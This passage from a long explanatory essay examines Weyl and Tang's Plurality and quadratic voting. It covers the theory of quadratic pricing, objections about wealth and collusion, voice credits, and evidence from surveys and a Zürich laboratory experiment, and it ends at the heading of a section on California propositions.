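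Weyl and Tang cite work by the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor as evidence that diversity is productive. In a 2013 paper, Ashraf and Galor used a population's migratory distance from Africa as a proxy for its diversity and found that economic development was highest at an intermediate level of diversity. This fits Weyl and Tang's picture of difference as a fuel that can also explode. But distance from Africa is related to many other things in a region's history, so the finding gives little support to any particular institution.

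### Depth, breadth and the loss of difference

Cooperation between people who are very different tends to be shallow. Weyl and Tang define the depth of cooperation as the extra value a fixed set of people create together, judged by their own standards. Breadth is the social and cultural distance the cooperation spans, not the number of people. A large family that shares a home, a language and a religion may find deep cooperation easier than five strangers on different continents.

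Weyl and Tang explain the trade-off partly by bandwidth, the amount of information people exchange. A market reduces most of what passes between buyer and seller to a price, so it can connect people who have almost nothing else in common. An intimate relationship uses all the senses, but few people can take part in it. Deliberation and voting lie in between. Deliberation is richer, but voting is easier to extend to millions. They compare these options to a production possibilities frontier, the curve economists use to show how much of one good a society must give up to get more of another. They want technology to push the whole curve outward.

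Cooperation can also use up the differences that made it valuable. Trade brings new foods to a city but may also make cities more alike. Couples grow similar, and political consensus can make party competition less vigorous. Weyl and Tang therefore want societies to regenerate diversity, much as an energy system must replenish its sources.

Weyl and Tang draw hope from cases in which contact produced something new. Systems biology grew out of biology, physics and computer science, and cooks who combined two cuisines invented dishes that belonged to neither. They also suggest that voting rules could help by giving less weight to support from people who have usually been allies. A party could then no longer win just by mobilizing the same bloc and would have to look for unfamiliar partners. The resulting coalitions would create new divisions that cut across the old ones.

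These examples show that differences can regenerate, but not that they do so as fast as cooperation erodes them. A new scientific field doesn't make up for the loss of a language. Weyl and Tang admit that nothing guarantees renewal, and that losing a difference may be desirable when it prevents conflict. Their list of human differences includes religion, profession and caste, and many people would rather see caste disappear. The principle of cooperation across difference does not identify which differences deserve renewal.

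### Overlapping authority

When many groups help create something, it is hard to say which should control it. Plurality illustrates this with the land of the San Francisco Bay Area, some of the most expensive in the world. Henry George, the nineteenth-century reformer, argued that land becomes valuable mainly because a community grows up around it, so its value should not belong to the individual owner. But he left open which community it should belong to. The Bay Area's cities are one candidate, but they have often blocked development. Stanford and Berkeley helped create Silicon Valley, but they relied on federal money and other universities. The software industry is global, but the world as a whole has a much weaker connection to the land than California does.

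Weyl and Tang conclude that value and property should belong to several of these groups to different degrees. Lawyers already divide ownership into the rights to use a thing, to alter or dispose of it, and to profit from it, and different groups could hold different rights. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, Buterin points to a related proposal by Ken Suzuki to make group membership a matter of degree, with benefits and obligations in proportion. A commuter might have a small say in the city where they work and a larger one where they live.

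Overlapping membership also lets people reject one authority without leaving every institution connected to it. Buterin's example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that warns of scams and rumors. Users can turn off the rumor filter and keep the one that checks links.

Weyl assigns decisions by his version of subsidiarity, in which broader bodies deal mainly with relations between groups. He notes that "polycentrism" would be an accurate but less accessible name for his position. The word is associated with the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who studied systems with many independent centers of decision. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues defended the many separate governments in America's metropolitan areas against reformers who wanted to merge them. Elinor Ostrom later found that large police departments did no better than small ones at patrolling similar neighborhoods,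 although services such as crime laboratories benefited from covering a wider area.

The Ostroms' work supports the idea that the right scale depends on the task. It does not show that communities can do without objectives, because a police department still needs to know what good patrolling is. Polycentric governance gives different bodies different objectives, which may conflict. According to City Journal, the Italian thinker Luigi Sturzo described a similar order in 1935 and expected contact between its centers to be "sometimes tolerant, sometimes combative". If a town and a river authority both claim control of a dam, someone has to decide which level is the right one. A court that made the final decision in all such disputes would have authority over every group, and subsidiarity alone gives no way to limit that authority.

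### Choosing without a complete ranking

A principle can guide choices even if it doesn't rank every option. Suppose a city could score three designs for a citizens' forum from 0 to 10 on how much cooperation each produces and how much diversity it preserves.

| Design | Cooperation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 4 |

Weyl and Tang's principle ranks B above A, because B does better on both counts, but it does not rank C against either. Likewise, pushing the whole frontier between depth and breadth outward is an improvement whichever mix people prefer, but choosing a point on it requires a further judgment.

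The gaps in the ranking can leave a city worse off. A city with design B might switch to C, since C is not clearly worse, and later switch from C to A for the same reason. It would then have less cooperation and less diversity than it started with. It can prevent this by adopting a rule never to accept an option that is worse on both counts than one it has already given up. Philosophers who defend incomplete preferences have proposed rules of this kind. A city that remembers its past choices can therefore avoid this mistake without settling exactly how much diversity a unit of cooperation is worth.

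A more practical worry is that the principle often gives no answer. Buterin notes that Plurality favors groups that bring something different from the dominant powers in a society. One person may conclude that billionaires add welcome variety to a world of similar nation-states, while another may conclude the same about active nation-states in a world of similar billionaires. Buterin expects people to answer according to how they already feel about the two groups. He also finds almost no notion in the book of better and worse ideas, only of gaining more by combining more perspectives. But a medical board, for example, needs to reject bad arguments as well as hear from different specialties.

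For these reasons Buterin recommends Plurality as a complement to a person's existing views. He still sees value in its generality, because he thinks principles organize large groups better than leaders or tasks do. A movement organized around a task has nothing to do once the task is finished.

Weyl hopes that a few rules will work well under many assumptions. If they do, the principle's vagueness will be less of a problem. But in his 2022 essay, he lists as an open question how well a rule designed for one model would perform in another.

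### Who chooses the details

Whoever designs the rules will fill the gaps a principle leaves. Weyl had warned about this power in his 2019 essay, where he defined technocracy as leaving most policy to experts who use formal methods to optimize social outcomes. He argued that these experts come from a narrow part of society and treat assumptions with political consequences as technical details. For instance, economists who design school assignment systems apply principles of justice within one district. In his view, this gives an appearance of fairness while closing off debate about desegregation and taxes.

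Weyl asked designers to pursue fidelity and legibility as well as optimality. A design has more fidelity when it captures more of what matters in the world, and it is legible when outsiders can understand it well enough to criticize and change it. Fidelity and legibility conflict because a more faithful model is usually more complicated. Weyl included much of *Radical Markets* in his criticism.

In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that Weyl had conflated several distinctions, including experts against the public and fixed mechanisms against human judgment. Experts planned Brasília, a standard example of failure, but they also planned mass vaccination and the interstate highways. Alexander argued that a mechanism is valuable because it limits people's discretion. An admissions officer can reject Asian applicants one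 at a time without anyone noticing, whereas the whole country could inspect a biased formula, which would also be a less precise way to discriminate.

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had a limited grasp of the rationalist community he had criticized, to which Alexander belongs. He also pointed out that he is best known for designing mechanisms, and said his complaint was about experts who will not justify their designs in terms that people who think differently can accept. Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten that "technocracy" had become vague enough for Weyl to apply it only to experts he disliked. Alexander had read Weyl's criticism of a government auction of broadcasting frequencies and still couldn't tell whether Weyl or the auction's designers were right, so he doubted that a public debate would settle it. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* argues that Weyl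 is a technocrat himself, and rates the Covid plan he helped write at Harvard well below Tang's response in Taiwan.

Two of Alexander's readers had worked on drawing electoral districts, one of his examples of a task better left to a formula. One pointed out that someone has to decide whether the software counts children, noncitizens and prisoners, so no formula is free of value judgments. The other had written redistricting software for the Florida Senate, where a state constitutional amendment required compact districts. Nobody thought "compact" was well defined, but the rule still obstructed legislators who wanted to favor their own party, and the state supreme court threw out their plan.

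The Florida case supports Alexander because it shows that even a rough written standard gives opponents something to enforce. A social welfare function with published weights would do the same, since anyone could see whose interests counted for how much. Weyl and Tang's principle gives critics less to hold a designer to, so their approach depends more on whether the public can understand each rule. Weyl doubts that a formal test could measure how understandable a rule is. He mentions one definition of an "obvious" mechanism under which chess counts as easy to play and an ordinary conversation as extremely complicated.

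## Quadratic voting: the rule and the proof behind it

Quadratic voting (QV) was the first of the rules that Weyl and Tang now recommend. Weyl designed it to maximize the sum of everyone's gains and losses, which is the kind of social welfare function that he and Tang now distrust. Nobody has to calculate the sum, because if the rule's assumptions hold, people who vote purely in their own interest will together choose the option that benefits the group most.

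### One vote from start to finish

Suppose three households vote on whether to hold a street festival. Two of them would each gain $200 from it. The third, which has a newborn baby, would lose $600. The festival would do $200 more harm than good, but majority rule would approve it by two votes to one.

Under QV, each household may buy as many votes as it likes, for or against the festival. The price of v votes is v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. If the two supporters buy one vote each and the opponent buys three, the festival loses by three votes to two.

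The organizer then returns the money. Posner and Weyl would give everyone an equal share of the total. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) instead divides each payment equally among the other voters, so nobody's refund depends on their own votes. In that version, each supporter pays $1 and gets back $5, which is half of the opponent's $9 and half of the other supporter's $1. The opponent pays $9 and gets back $1, ending up $8 poorer but avoiding a loss of $600.

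In a large town, the refund fully compensates people who care only a little. Posner and Weyl give the example of 1,000 residents who together spend $10,000 on votes. Each gets $10 back, so a resident who spent $9 on three votes comes out $1 ahead, before counting any gain or loss from the decision itself.

### Why the price is the square

The number of votes a household buys depends on two quantities. One is its stake, u, the difference in dollars that the decision makes to it. The other is p, the amount by which one more vote raises the chance of the result it wants. Buying v votes raises that chance by p × v, so the household's expected gain after paying for them is

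p·u·v − v²

Every additional vote is worth the same amount, p·u, but costs more than the one before. At v votes, the price is rising at a rate of 2v dollars per vote (the derivative of v²). The household should stop buying when that rate equals p·u, which gives

v = p·u / 2

If each vote in the festival election shifts the chance by 1%, a supporter buys 0.01 × 200 / 2 = 1 vote and the opponent buys 0.01 × 600 / 2 = 3, as in the example. Now count opponents' stakes and votes as negative and add up everyone's purchases. If p is the same for all n voters, the total is

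V = (p/2) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The total is positive exactly when the gains exceed the losses. The organizer doesn't need to know p or anybody's stake.

A flat price doesn't have this property. Posner and Weyl imagine a project that would benefit one resident, Pro, by $1,000 and harm another, Con, by $50. Votes cost $1 each, and each shifts the project's chance of passing by 1%. A vote is therefore worth $10 to Pro, who buys many and stops only when further votes have much less effect, but only 50 cents to Con, who buys none. If there are 21 people like Con, the project passes unopposed even though it does $1,050 of harm for $1,000 of benefit. Under QV, Pro would buy 5 votes and each of the others would buy a quarter of a vote, so the project would lose by 5.25 to 5.

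More generally, if v votes cost v to the power a, the same reasoning shows that votes are proportional to u to the power 1/(a − 1). With a = 2, that power is 1, so votes are proportional to stakes. The table applies other prices to the festival, first with its two supporters and then with five. The festival should fail with two supporters, who together gain $400 against a loss of $600, and pass with five, who together gain $1,000.

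| Price of v votes | Opponent's votes for each vote a supporter casts | Result with two supporters | Result with five supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 9 | Fails | Fails |
| v² | 3 | Fails | Passes |
| v³ | about 1.7 | Passes | Passes |
| One person, one vote | 1 | Passes | Passes |

As *a* approaches 1, the price becomes nearly flat and the voter with the largest stake becomes a dictator. As *a* grows very large, everyone buys one vote, which is ordinary majority rule. In *Quadratic Voting* (2018), Weyl and the statistician Steven Lalley proved that only a quadratic price gives the right answer for every value of *p*, every size of group and every pattern of stakes. Their proof assumes that all voters agree on *p*.

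### What happens in a large population

In an election, p depends on how many votes everyone else buys, and their purchases depend on what they expect others to buy. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) therefore drops the assumption of a common p and works out what rational voters would do.

Their model has two options and N voters. Each voter's stake is drawn independently from the same bounded probability distribution. Voters know the distribution and their own stake, but not anyone else's. They maximize their expected gain in money. Near a tie, the result shifts gradually from one option to the other, as it might if a close vote led to a recount. Lalley and Weyl study equilibria in which people with equal stakes buy equal numbers of votes and nobody could do better by buying a different number.

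They measure how far the rule falls short by its expected inefficiency:

EI = ½ − E[U × R] / (2 × E|U|)

Here U is the sum of all stakes, R is +1 if the measure passes and −1 if it fails, and E is the average over all the electorates the distribution could produce. A rule that always picks the better option scores 0, one that always picks the worse option scores 1, and a coin toss scores ½.

Lalley and Weyl proved that the expected inefficiency of QV approaches zero as the number of voters, N, grows, a property economists call asymptotic efficiency. The proof does not guarantee an efficient outcome in any particular election or establish how many voters are enough. In their shorter paper, Lalley and Weyl say that expected inefficiency usually shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so it would be about a tenth as large in an electorate ten times the size.

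The proof is difficult because p is not the same for everyone. Suppose the average resident of a large city favors a measure. The measure is almost certain to pass, so each supporter has little reason to buy votes. But if supporters bought hardly any, a single determined opponent could overturn the result for a few dollars. If they bought so many that no opponent would try, a tie would become practically impossible and they would again have no reason to buy. In equilibrium, the supporters' total stays close to a fixed number however large the city is. That number is just high enough that only an opponent at the very end of the distribution would pay to beat it.

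Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. An extremist buys enough votes to defeat everyone else, even though the measure would benefit the city. But the chance that the electorate contains one is roughly proportional to 1/N, so a city of a million is about a hundredth as likely to have one as a town of 10,000. Everybody else buys votes almost exactly in proportion to their stake.

A small group is less predictable. Posner and Weyl describe a committee with several moderate members on one side and one extreme member on the other. The moderates don't know how strongly the extreme member feels, so the two sides estimate the chance of a tie differently. Depending on the stakes, the extreme member may buy too few votes and lose when they should win, or buy enough to beat moderates who expected an easy victory. In simulations that Posner and Weyl cite, groups of a few dozen almost always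 chose efficiently.

The assumption that voters' stakes are independent is a bigger problem for pluralists than the size of the group, because it leaves out the relationships between voters. Weyl later criticized QV for ignoring these relationships.

### Where the idea came from

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people can always gain by misreporting how much they want a public good, and many of his colleagues concluded that the problem had no solution. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the solution to the principle that people should pay the costs their choices impose on others. In William Vickrey's 1961 auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the runner-up.

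Edward Clarke applied the principle to public decisions in 1971. Each person states what a project is worth to them, the side with the larger total wins, and anyone whose statement changed the result pays what the others lost by it. In the festival vote, the opponent would pay $400, because the two supporters would have gained that much without the opponent. Each person does best under this rule by answering honestly, but two people can easily cheat together. If each supporter claims the festival is worth $1,000, it passes by $2,000 to $600. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough to pass it.

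QV can be understood as charging voters in advance for the harm their votes are likely to do to others. Suppose the other voters' net stake is equally likely to be any amount near zero. A voter who adds $10 of weight to one side changes the result only if the others favor the other side by less than $10, and in those cases they lose $5 on average. Adding $20 is twice as likely to change the result, and the average loss doubles to $10. The expected harm is therefore four times as great, just as two votes cost four times as much as one.

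In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard were the first to propose quadratic prices for collective decisions. In 1980, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave the first version of the argument that only quadratic prices will work. Both pairs studied decisions about quantities, such as how large a park should be. Weyl reached the argument independently and applied it to choices between two options, and Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang separately proposed a closely related rule. Plurality traces the idea back further, to Lionel Penrose's 1946 work on square roots in weighted voting.

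### More than two options

A vote among several sites for a school needs a more general rule. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) describes one that lets each person buy votes for or against every option. Someone who casts 4 votes for one site, 3 against another and 1 for a third pays 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 times the basic price, and the other voters share the money.

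The site with the most net votes doesn't automatically win. If the options have net totals V₁, V₂ and so on, option k wins with probability

e^(V_k) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + …)

where e is about 2.718. With three sites at 3, 1 and 0 net votes, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Because every additional vote changes these probabilities a little, people always have some reason to buy votes.

Eguia and colleagues proved that, as the group grows, the probability of choosing the option with the greatest total value approaches one and each person's payment approaches zero. People must be able to vote against options, because otherwise the group can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium. The proof also assumes that people's values are independent and that no two options have the same average value.

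They acknowledge that their result may fail in small groups, when preferences are correlated or when people collude, and that it does not account for a dollar meaning more to some people than to others. For this last reason they do not propose quadratic voting as the main way for democracies to make decisions. They think it better suits large bodies of firms, such as the US Chamber of Commerce with its 300,000 members.

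A theorem about what happens as a group grows without limit gives little information about a group of 200. In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, Monroe and Waggoner (2024) gave the first welfare guarantee for this rule that covers groups of a finite size, without assuming anything about how values are distributed, though they do assume that voters know one another's values. The guarantee depends less on the number of people than on the ratio of the group's total welfare to the largest stake any one person has. A full analysis of three or more options remains an open problem.

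### Rich and poor voters

Wealth can still decide the outcome under quadratic voting, because the stakes in these proofs are amounts of money and a rich person will usually pay more than a poor one for the same benefit. Suppose one rich resident would pay $1,000 to keep a bus route off their street, while nine poorer residents, who feel just as strongly, would each pay $100 to have it. At p = 1%, the rich resident buys 5 votes and the others buy half a vote each, so the bus route loses by 5 votes to 4.5. The rich resident wins despite paying 100 times as much as each of the others for 10 times the votes.

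Posner and Weyl answer that the rich could not use QV simply to take money from the poor. In their example, a law would take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of a population and give $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. In a town of 100 people, one would gain $50 and fifty would lose $1 each. The winner would spend at most $49, enough for seven votes, while the losers could cast 25 votes by spending 25 cents each.

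That comparison assumes the losers all pay. If everyone has the same p, the gains and losses cancel out and the vote is a tie, though any administrative cost would tip it against the law. A law that took money from the rich to give to the poor would fail for the same reason. Posner and Weyl expect QV to support redistribution anyway, because many rich people care about the poor and people unsure of their future income want insurance against losing it. These reasons apply to votes on taxes but not to votes on bus routes.

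Posner and Weyl also apply the rule to Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California with 52% of the vote. They suppose that the 8% of voters who made the difference would have paid $6,000 each to ban it, and that about 4%, mostly gay and lesbian voters, would have paid $20,000 each to keep it legal. If p is 0.1%, the supporters of the ban buy 3 votes each and the opponents buy 10. For every 100 voters, that is 24 votes for the ban and 40 against. But they concede that the ban would still have passed if gay and lesbian voters had been too few or too poor. They reply that courts and ordinary majorities don't reliably protect such minorities either.

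### Voice credits

The obvious remedy is to replace dollars with voice credits, which everyone receives in equal numbers and can spend only on votes. A person with 100 credits could cast 10 votes on one issue, 6 on one and 8 on another (36 + 64 = 100), or one vote on each of 100 issues. Legislators in Colorado used a version of this to set budget priorities.

Credits remove the influence of wealth, but they also change what a vote measures. People who pay in dollars give up other things they could have bought. If credits have no other use, people lose nothing by spending them all, so their votes show only which issues matter more to them than others. Suppose Ana would gain $300 from a festival and $400 from a park. Ben and Carl would each lose $3 from the festival and gain $4 from the park. If all three have 100 credits and see the same p on both issues, each puts 6 votes on the festival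 and 8 on the park. The festival fails by 12 votes to 6, although it would bring Ana $300 and cost Ben and Carl a total of $6.

This result is a defect if the aim is to maximize the sum of gains, but it may be fair if the aim is to give each person an equal say, because nobody gets more influence by caring more about everything. Lalley and Weyl accept the second standard in *Quadratic Voting*. They assume that society considers the distribution of credits fair, and define the best outcome as the one worth the most in credits. They also assume that people vote on so many small issues that a saved credit always has a later use. Given these assumptions and this definition, their theorem also holds for credits, but it no longer shows that the group maximizes well-being in the ordinary sense.

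Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, were the first to formally study elections in which people divide a fixed budget among several options. They argue that the theorem of Eguia and colleagues should extend to fixed budgets in large groups, since the payments it predicts become so small that any budget would cover them. This is doubtful because the payments shrink as a result of people preferring to keep their money, whereas people in Georgescu and colleagues' model have no reason to keep credits.

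They also compare QV with established voting systems. One weakness is that people may do better by giving another option more votes than their favorite. Someone who loves the library, likes the pool and hates the bus line should spend nothing on the library if it has no chance, and use the credits to help the pool beat the bus line. An advantage is that adding a near-copy of a losing option doesn't change the winner. But the proof assumes that people leave their other votes unchanged, which they can't do if they have already spent all their credits and want to support the new option.

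### Disagreement about the chance of a tie

If people estimate p differently, their votes no longer match their stakes. Suppose the festival's opponent thinks each vote shifts the chance by 0.5%, while the supporters still think it is 1%. The opponent then buys 1.5 votes instead of 3, and the harmful festival passes by 2 to 1.5.

Weyl examined what such mistakes do in large populations. If they are unrelated to people's stakes, they act as random noise. When the two sides are evenly balanced, expected inefficiency approaches

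½ − 1 / (2√(1 + s²))

where s is the standard deviation of people's beliefs about p, as a fraction of the average belief. With s = 0.5 the figure is about 5%. Majority rule scores about 10% in the same situation if stakes follow a bell curve, so by this formula QV keeps its advantage until s reaches about three quarters. When one side is clearly ahead, overestimating p can even help. People buy more votes than they rationally should, and an extremist finds it harder to outbid them.

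Mistakes that favor one side are more worrying. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so supporters of the weaker side expect a closer result than their opponents do. In 2012, according to Weyl, Republicans thought a close presidential election more likely than Democrats did. Under QV, the weaker side would therefore buy more votes than its stakes justify. The bias limits itself, because a side that gained too much from it would no longer be the weaker one. QV's inefficiency was at most 5% in all of Weyl's examples. In a case modeled on Proposition 8, it was 4%, compared with 47% for majority rule. But majority rule did better in some cases. When opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, it makes no errors in a large population, while QV's inefficiency can reach 2.2%.

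### A hundred credits in one hand or in a hundred

One person who spends 100 credits on an issue casts 10 votes, while 100 people who spend one credit each cast 100 votes in total. A lone voter would need 10,000 credits to match them. In general, n people who split B credits equally cast √(n × B) votes in total.

The rule is meant to work this way when the hundred people decide independently, because wide support for a project suggests wide benefit. But the tally is the same if one person has persuaded or paid the other 99 to follow instructions. In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, the economist Robin Hanson says collusion is his biggest worry about QV, ahead of the objection about wealth.

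Friends can collude without any money changing hands. *quadratic voting and collusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two people with a budget of 100 each who care about different causes. If each spends everything on their own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If both put 50 into each cause, each cause gets 2 × √50, or about 14. A secret ballot gives each friend a reason to cheat, because a friend who spends all 100 on their own cause while the other still puts 50 into it gets about 17 votes for it. According to the post, this probably wouldn't stop many people, because friends usually keep their promises.

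Some readers of the post replied that this is just politics. The Teamsters union supported the civil rights movement, and few people would call that collusion. The post answers that QV is supposed to measure how much people care, and the measurement fails when they can use fewer credits by spreading votes among several people. The readers are right that other voting systems also reward people who organize. In QV, though, organizers benefit even from recruiting someone who has no opinion on the issue and has been saving credits for something else.

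When votes cost money, people who collude want to buy more of them. If M people act in their joint interest, each counts the benefit to all of them, and Weyl shows that the group buys M times as many votes as its members would separately. If the two festival supporters collude, each acts as though the stake were $400 and buys 2 votes, so the festival passes by 4 to 3.

Weyl admits that in an electorate the size of California's, a secret group of as few as three to seven people, by his estimate, could do damage if they had extreme stakes and nobody suspected them. He then considers two forces that work against such a group.

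Members have a reason to cheat. A festival supporter who secretly goes back to buying one vote saves $3 and gives up a 1% chance of $200, worth $2. Weyl finds this temptation strong when the sides are evenly balanced. It is weaker when a group wants to overturn a likely result, because each member's votes make the others' more useful. Even then, he estimates that a group in California would need nearly 100 members for the scheme to hold together.

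If other voters suspect collusion, they will expect a closer result and buy more votes themselves. With that response, a group made up of the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage would raise QV's expected inefficiency in the Proposition 8 case from 0.058% to about 0.5%, and a group would need roughly a thousand people to do serious damage. Weyl relied on approximations and didn't fully prove these results, and he put his confidence in the results on collusion at 90% or more.

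His reply works better for secret conspiracies than for ordinary politics. He expects the authorities to detect a group of a thousand, but a party, union or church can coordinate far more people openly and legally. The response by other voters also depends on money, because people with a fixed budget of credits can buy more votes on one issue only by giving up votes on another.

Georgescu and colleagues think the members of Weyl's groups are too selfless. Suppose two voters on the same side plan to buy 1 vote and 3 votes, for $1 and $9. If they bought 2 each, they would get the same 4 votes for $8 instead of $10, but the first voter would pay $4 instead of $1 and so has no reason to agree. Georgescu and colleagues therefore count only schemes that leave no member worse off. This rules out many one-time deals, but not those in which members compensate one another or trade favors across issues,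 as the two friends do.

Weyl and Tang no longer defend QV as a complete solution. In Plurality they write that the rule is optimal only if each voter is perfectly unified internally and perfectly uncoordinated with everyone else, and they describe a society in which neither condition holds. They would keep the square root but apply it to connected groups as well as to individuals.

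## Quadratic voting in experiments and real decisions

The proofs about quadratic voting (QV) assume people who calculate well and act alone. Researchers have tried the rule on ordinary people in a laboratory and in opinion surveys, and legislators in Colorado used it for several years to rank spending bills. There is good evidence that people can fill in a QV ballot correctly. That doesn't guarantee that their votes show how much they care about each issue, but the evidence that they do is fairly good. There is little evidence that QV leads groups to better decisions, and it may not do so even when votes do show how much people care.

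### Filling in the ballot

In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues describe an online survey that about 3,200 registered American voters completed in February 2016. It asked about ten policies, including a ban on abortion and a higher minimum wage. One randomly chosen group answered on a seven-point Likert scale, the standard survey format, from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Another group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, under the usual quadratic rule. A third group took the Likert survey and then the QV one.

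The unfamiliar format put off few people. Of those who qualified for the survey, 68% completed the Likert version and 65% the QV version, although the QV version began with a 90-second video. People took about 30 seconds longer on the QV version and changed their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the Likert scale. Quarfoot and colleagues see these changes as a sign of careful thought. Some are probably just budgeting, because a person who runs short of credits has to take votes away from something. People liked QV slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the Likert survey.

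Dropping out was more of a problem in a later American survey, reported in *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024). Of the people given QV, 6% abandoned the survey, compared with 1% of those given other formats. The dropouts didn't differ noticeably from the rest in party or ideology.

A budget of whole credits can also distort answers. Suppose someone with 100 credits casts 7 votes on one issue, 5 on another, 4 on a third and 3 on a fourth. That costs 49 + 25 + 16 + 9 = 99 credits. The last credit can't buy another vote on any of those issues, so the person can spend it only by voting on an issue they had meant to leave alone. Quarfoot and colleagues found suspiciously few zeros in their data and think this may be the reason. They suggest selling fractions of votes or letting people save credits for later.

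The arithmetic is a smaller obstacle, since software can do it. Plurality cites the strategy game Civilization VI, in which players buy votes in a world congress under a variant of QV. Each player's first vote is free and further votes cost 10 units of the game's currency, then 20, then 30, but players need to know only the price of their next vote.

### Votes as a measure of intensity

Among people who took both of Quarfoot and colleagues' surveys, 13% gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight of the ten policies on the Likert scale, while 7% cast three or more votes on at least eight policies on the QV ballot. Opinions that had piled up at the ends of the Likert scale formed something closer to a bell curve under QV. Quarfoot and colleagues call this moderation, but it doesn't show that the QV answers are more accurate. Much of it follows from the budget, since a person who spreads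 100 credits evenly over ten policies can cast only three votes on each.

A better test is whether the votes predict what people do. Quarfoot and colleagues asked people which issues they would like more information on, so that they could take action. Of the answers that gave the strongest support on the Likert scale, 42% came with such a request. QV split the strong supporters into finer groups. Those who cast exactly three votes asked for information less than 42% of the time, and those who cast four or more asked more often. This is still a limited test, because people gave up nothing by asking.

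Cavaillé and colleagues set their participants harder tasks. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the US population, again on ten policies. They randomly assigned each person a Likert scale, a Likert scale followed by a question about the issue's personal importance, or a QV ballot with 100 credits. Everyone also entered a lottery for 40 prizes of $100 and could promise part of any winnings to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took a second survey, in which they could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and reward or punish another participant for that person's donations.

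On gun control, most people given the plain Likert scale chose the strongest support, whether or not they later donated. Supporters' answers varied more under QV, and those who cast fewer votes tended to give less. QV answers tracked donations on both issues better than Likert answers did, and the difference was statistically significant. In the smaller follow-up, the relationship between answers and behavior was at least twice as strong under QV as under the plain Likert scale on all four measures, though the estimates were less precise. Adding the importance question to the Likert scale strengthened the relationship by half at most. QV was therefore the most consistent of the three formats, but in the follow-up Cavaillé and colleagues could not rule out that the Likert scale with the importance question did at least as well.

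The choice of format can change what researchers conclude about politics. On the Likert scale, nearly everyone strongly favored equal pay for women and men, so the answers barely distinguished men from women. With QV, the more votes people cast for equal pay, the more likely they were to be women. Political scientists have often found that self-interest has little effect on opinions, and Cavaillé and colleagues suggest this is partly because the Likert scale doesn't record who cares most.

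With a fixed budget, people weigh each policy only against the others on the list, so one vote can reflect different amounts of concern in different people. Still, the comparisons using donations are between people, so the votes must carry some information about how people differ. Cavaillé and colleagues add that the QV answers contained more noise as well as more information, perhaps because the same budget is too tight for some people and too loose for others.

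The answers in both surveys also had no effect on any decision, so respondents had no reason to vote strategically. People may vote differently when they know their votes will determine an outcome.

### A laboratory election

In *One Man, One Bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2016) tested their version of the rule on 250 people in Zürich, with real money at stake. The participants formed 20 groups of eleven and 10 groups of three. In each round, a group chose between two options, A and B, and the computer randomly assigned each member a favorite. Members gained points if their favorite won and lost the same number if it didn't. The number was 10 with a probability of three quarters, and 70 otherwise. Members could buy up to ten votes at a quadratic price, and each received a refund equal to the average of what the others had paid.

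Suppose eight members each have 10 points at stake on A and three each have 70 at stake on B. Majority rule picks A, although B's supporters have 210 points at stake in total and A's have only 80. At the lower of the two prices in the experiment, theory predicts that A's supporters buy one vote each and B's supporters buy seven each, so B wins by 21 votes to 8.

Each group played 20 rounds under both rules and then chose one by majority vote for another 20 rounds. Eighteen of the 20 groups of eleven chose the quadratic rule, but only 4 of the 10 groups of three did. Some participants complained that others could buy no votes and still collect a refund, which is more noticeable in a small group.

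Goeree and Zhang scored the results from 100% for always choosing the better option to −100% for always choosing the worse one. The table compares the scores of groups that chose the quadratic rule with what majority rule would have scored in the same rounds if nobody had made a mistake.

| Group | Quadratic rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three members | 93% | 79% |
| Eleven members, lower price | 85% | 71% |
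| Eleven members, higher price | 89% | 71% |

The rule did well even though people did not vote as theory predicts. Those with little at stake bought more votes than predicted, which Goeree and Zhang can explain by assuming that people overestimate their chance of deciding the result. In groups of three, people bought an average of 1.61 votes instead of the predicted 1 when their stake was low, and 4.39 instead of 5 when it was high. At those averages, one strong opponent would still outvote two mild supporters, by 4.39 votes to 3.22. In larger groups, the rule was less reliable when a minority had more at stake than the majority. It chose correctly in only 55% of those rounds at the higher vote price and 43% at the lower one, although majority rule always gets such cases wrong.

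In groups of eleven, the people with high stakes, whom the rule is supposed to protect, did about as well at the lower price as they would have under majority rule, and worse at the higher price. They bought most of the votes, and the refunds passed much of what they paid to members with less at stake.

Goeree and Zhang's experiment is the clearest evidence that QV can improve decisions, though it tested QV under favorable conditions. They set the stakes themselves, so they knew which option was better, and they drew each person's stakes independently. They name collusion as a potential weakness of QV but did not test it.

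### Four California propositions

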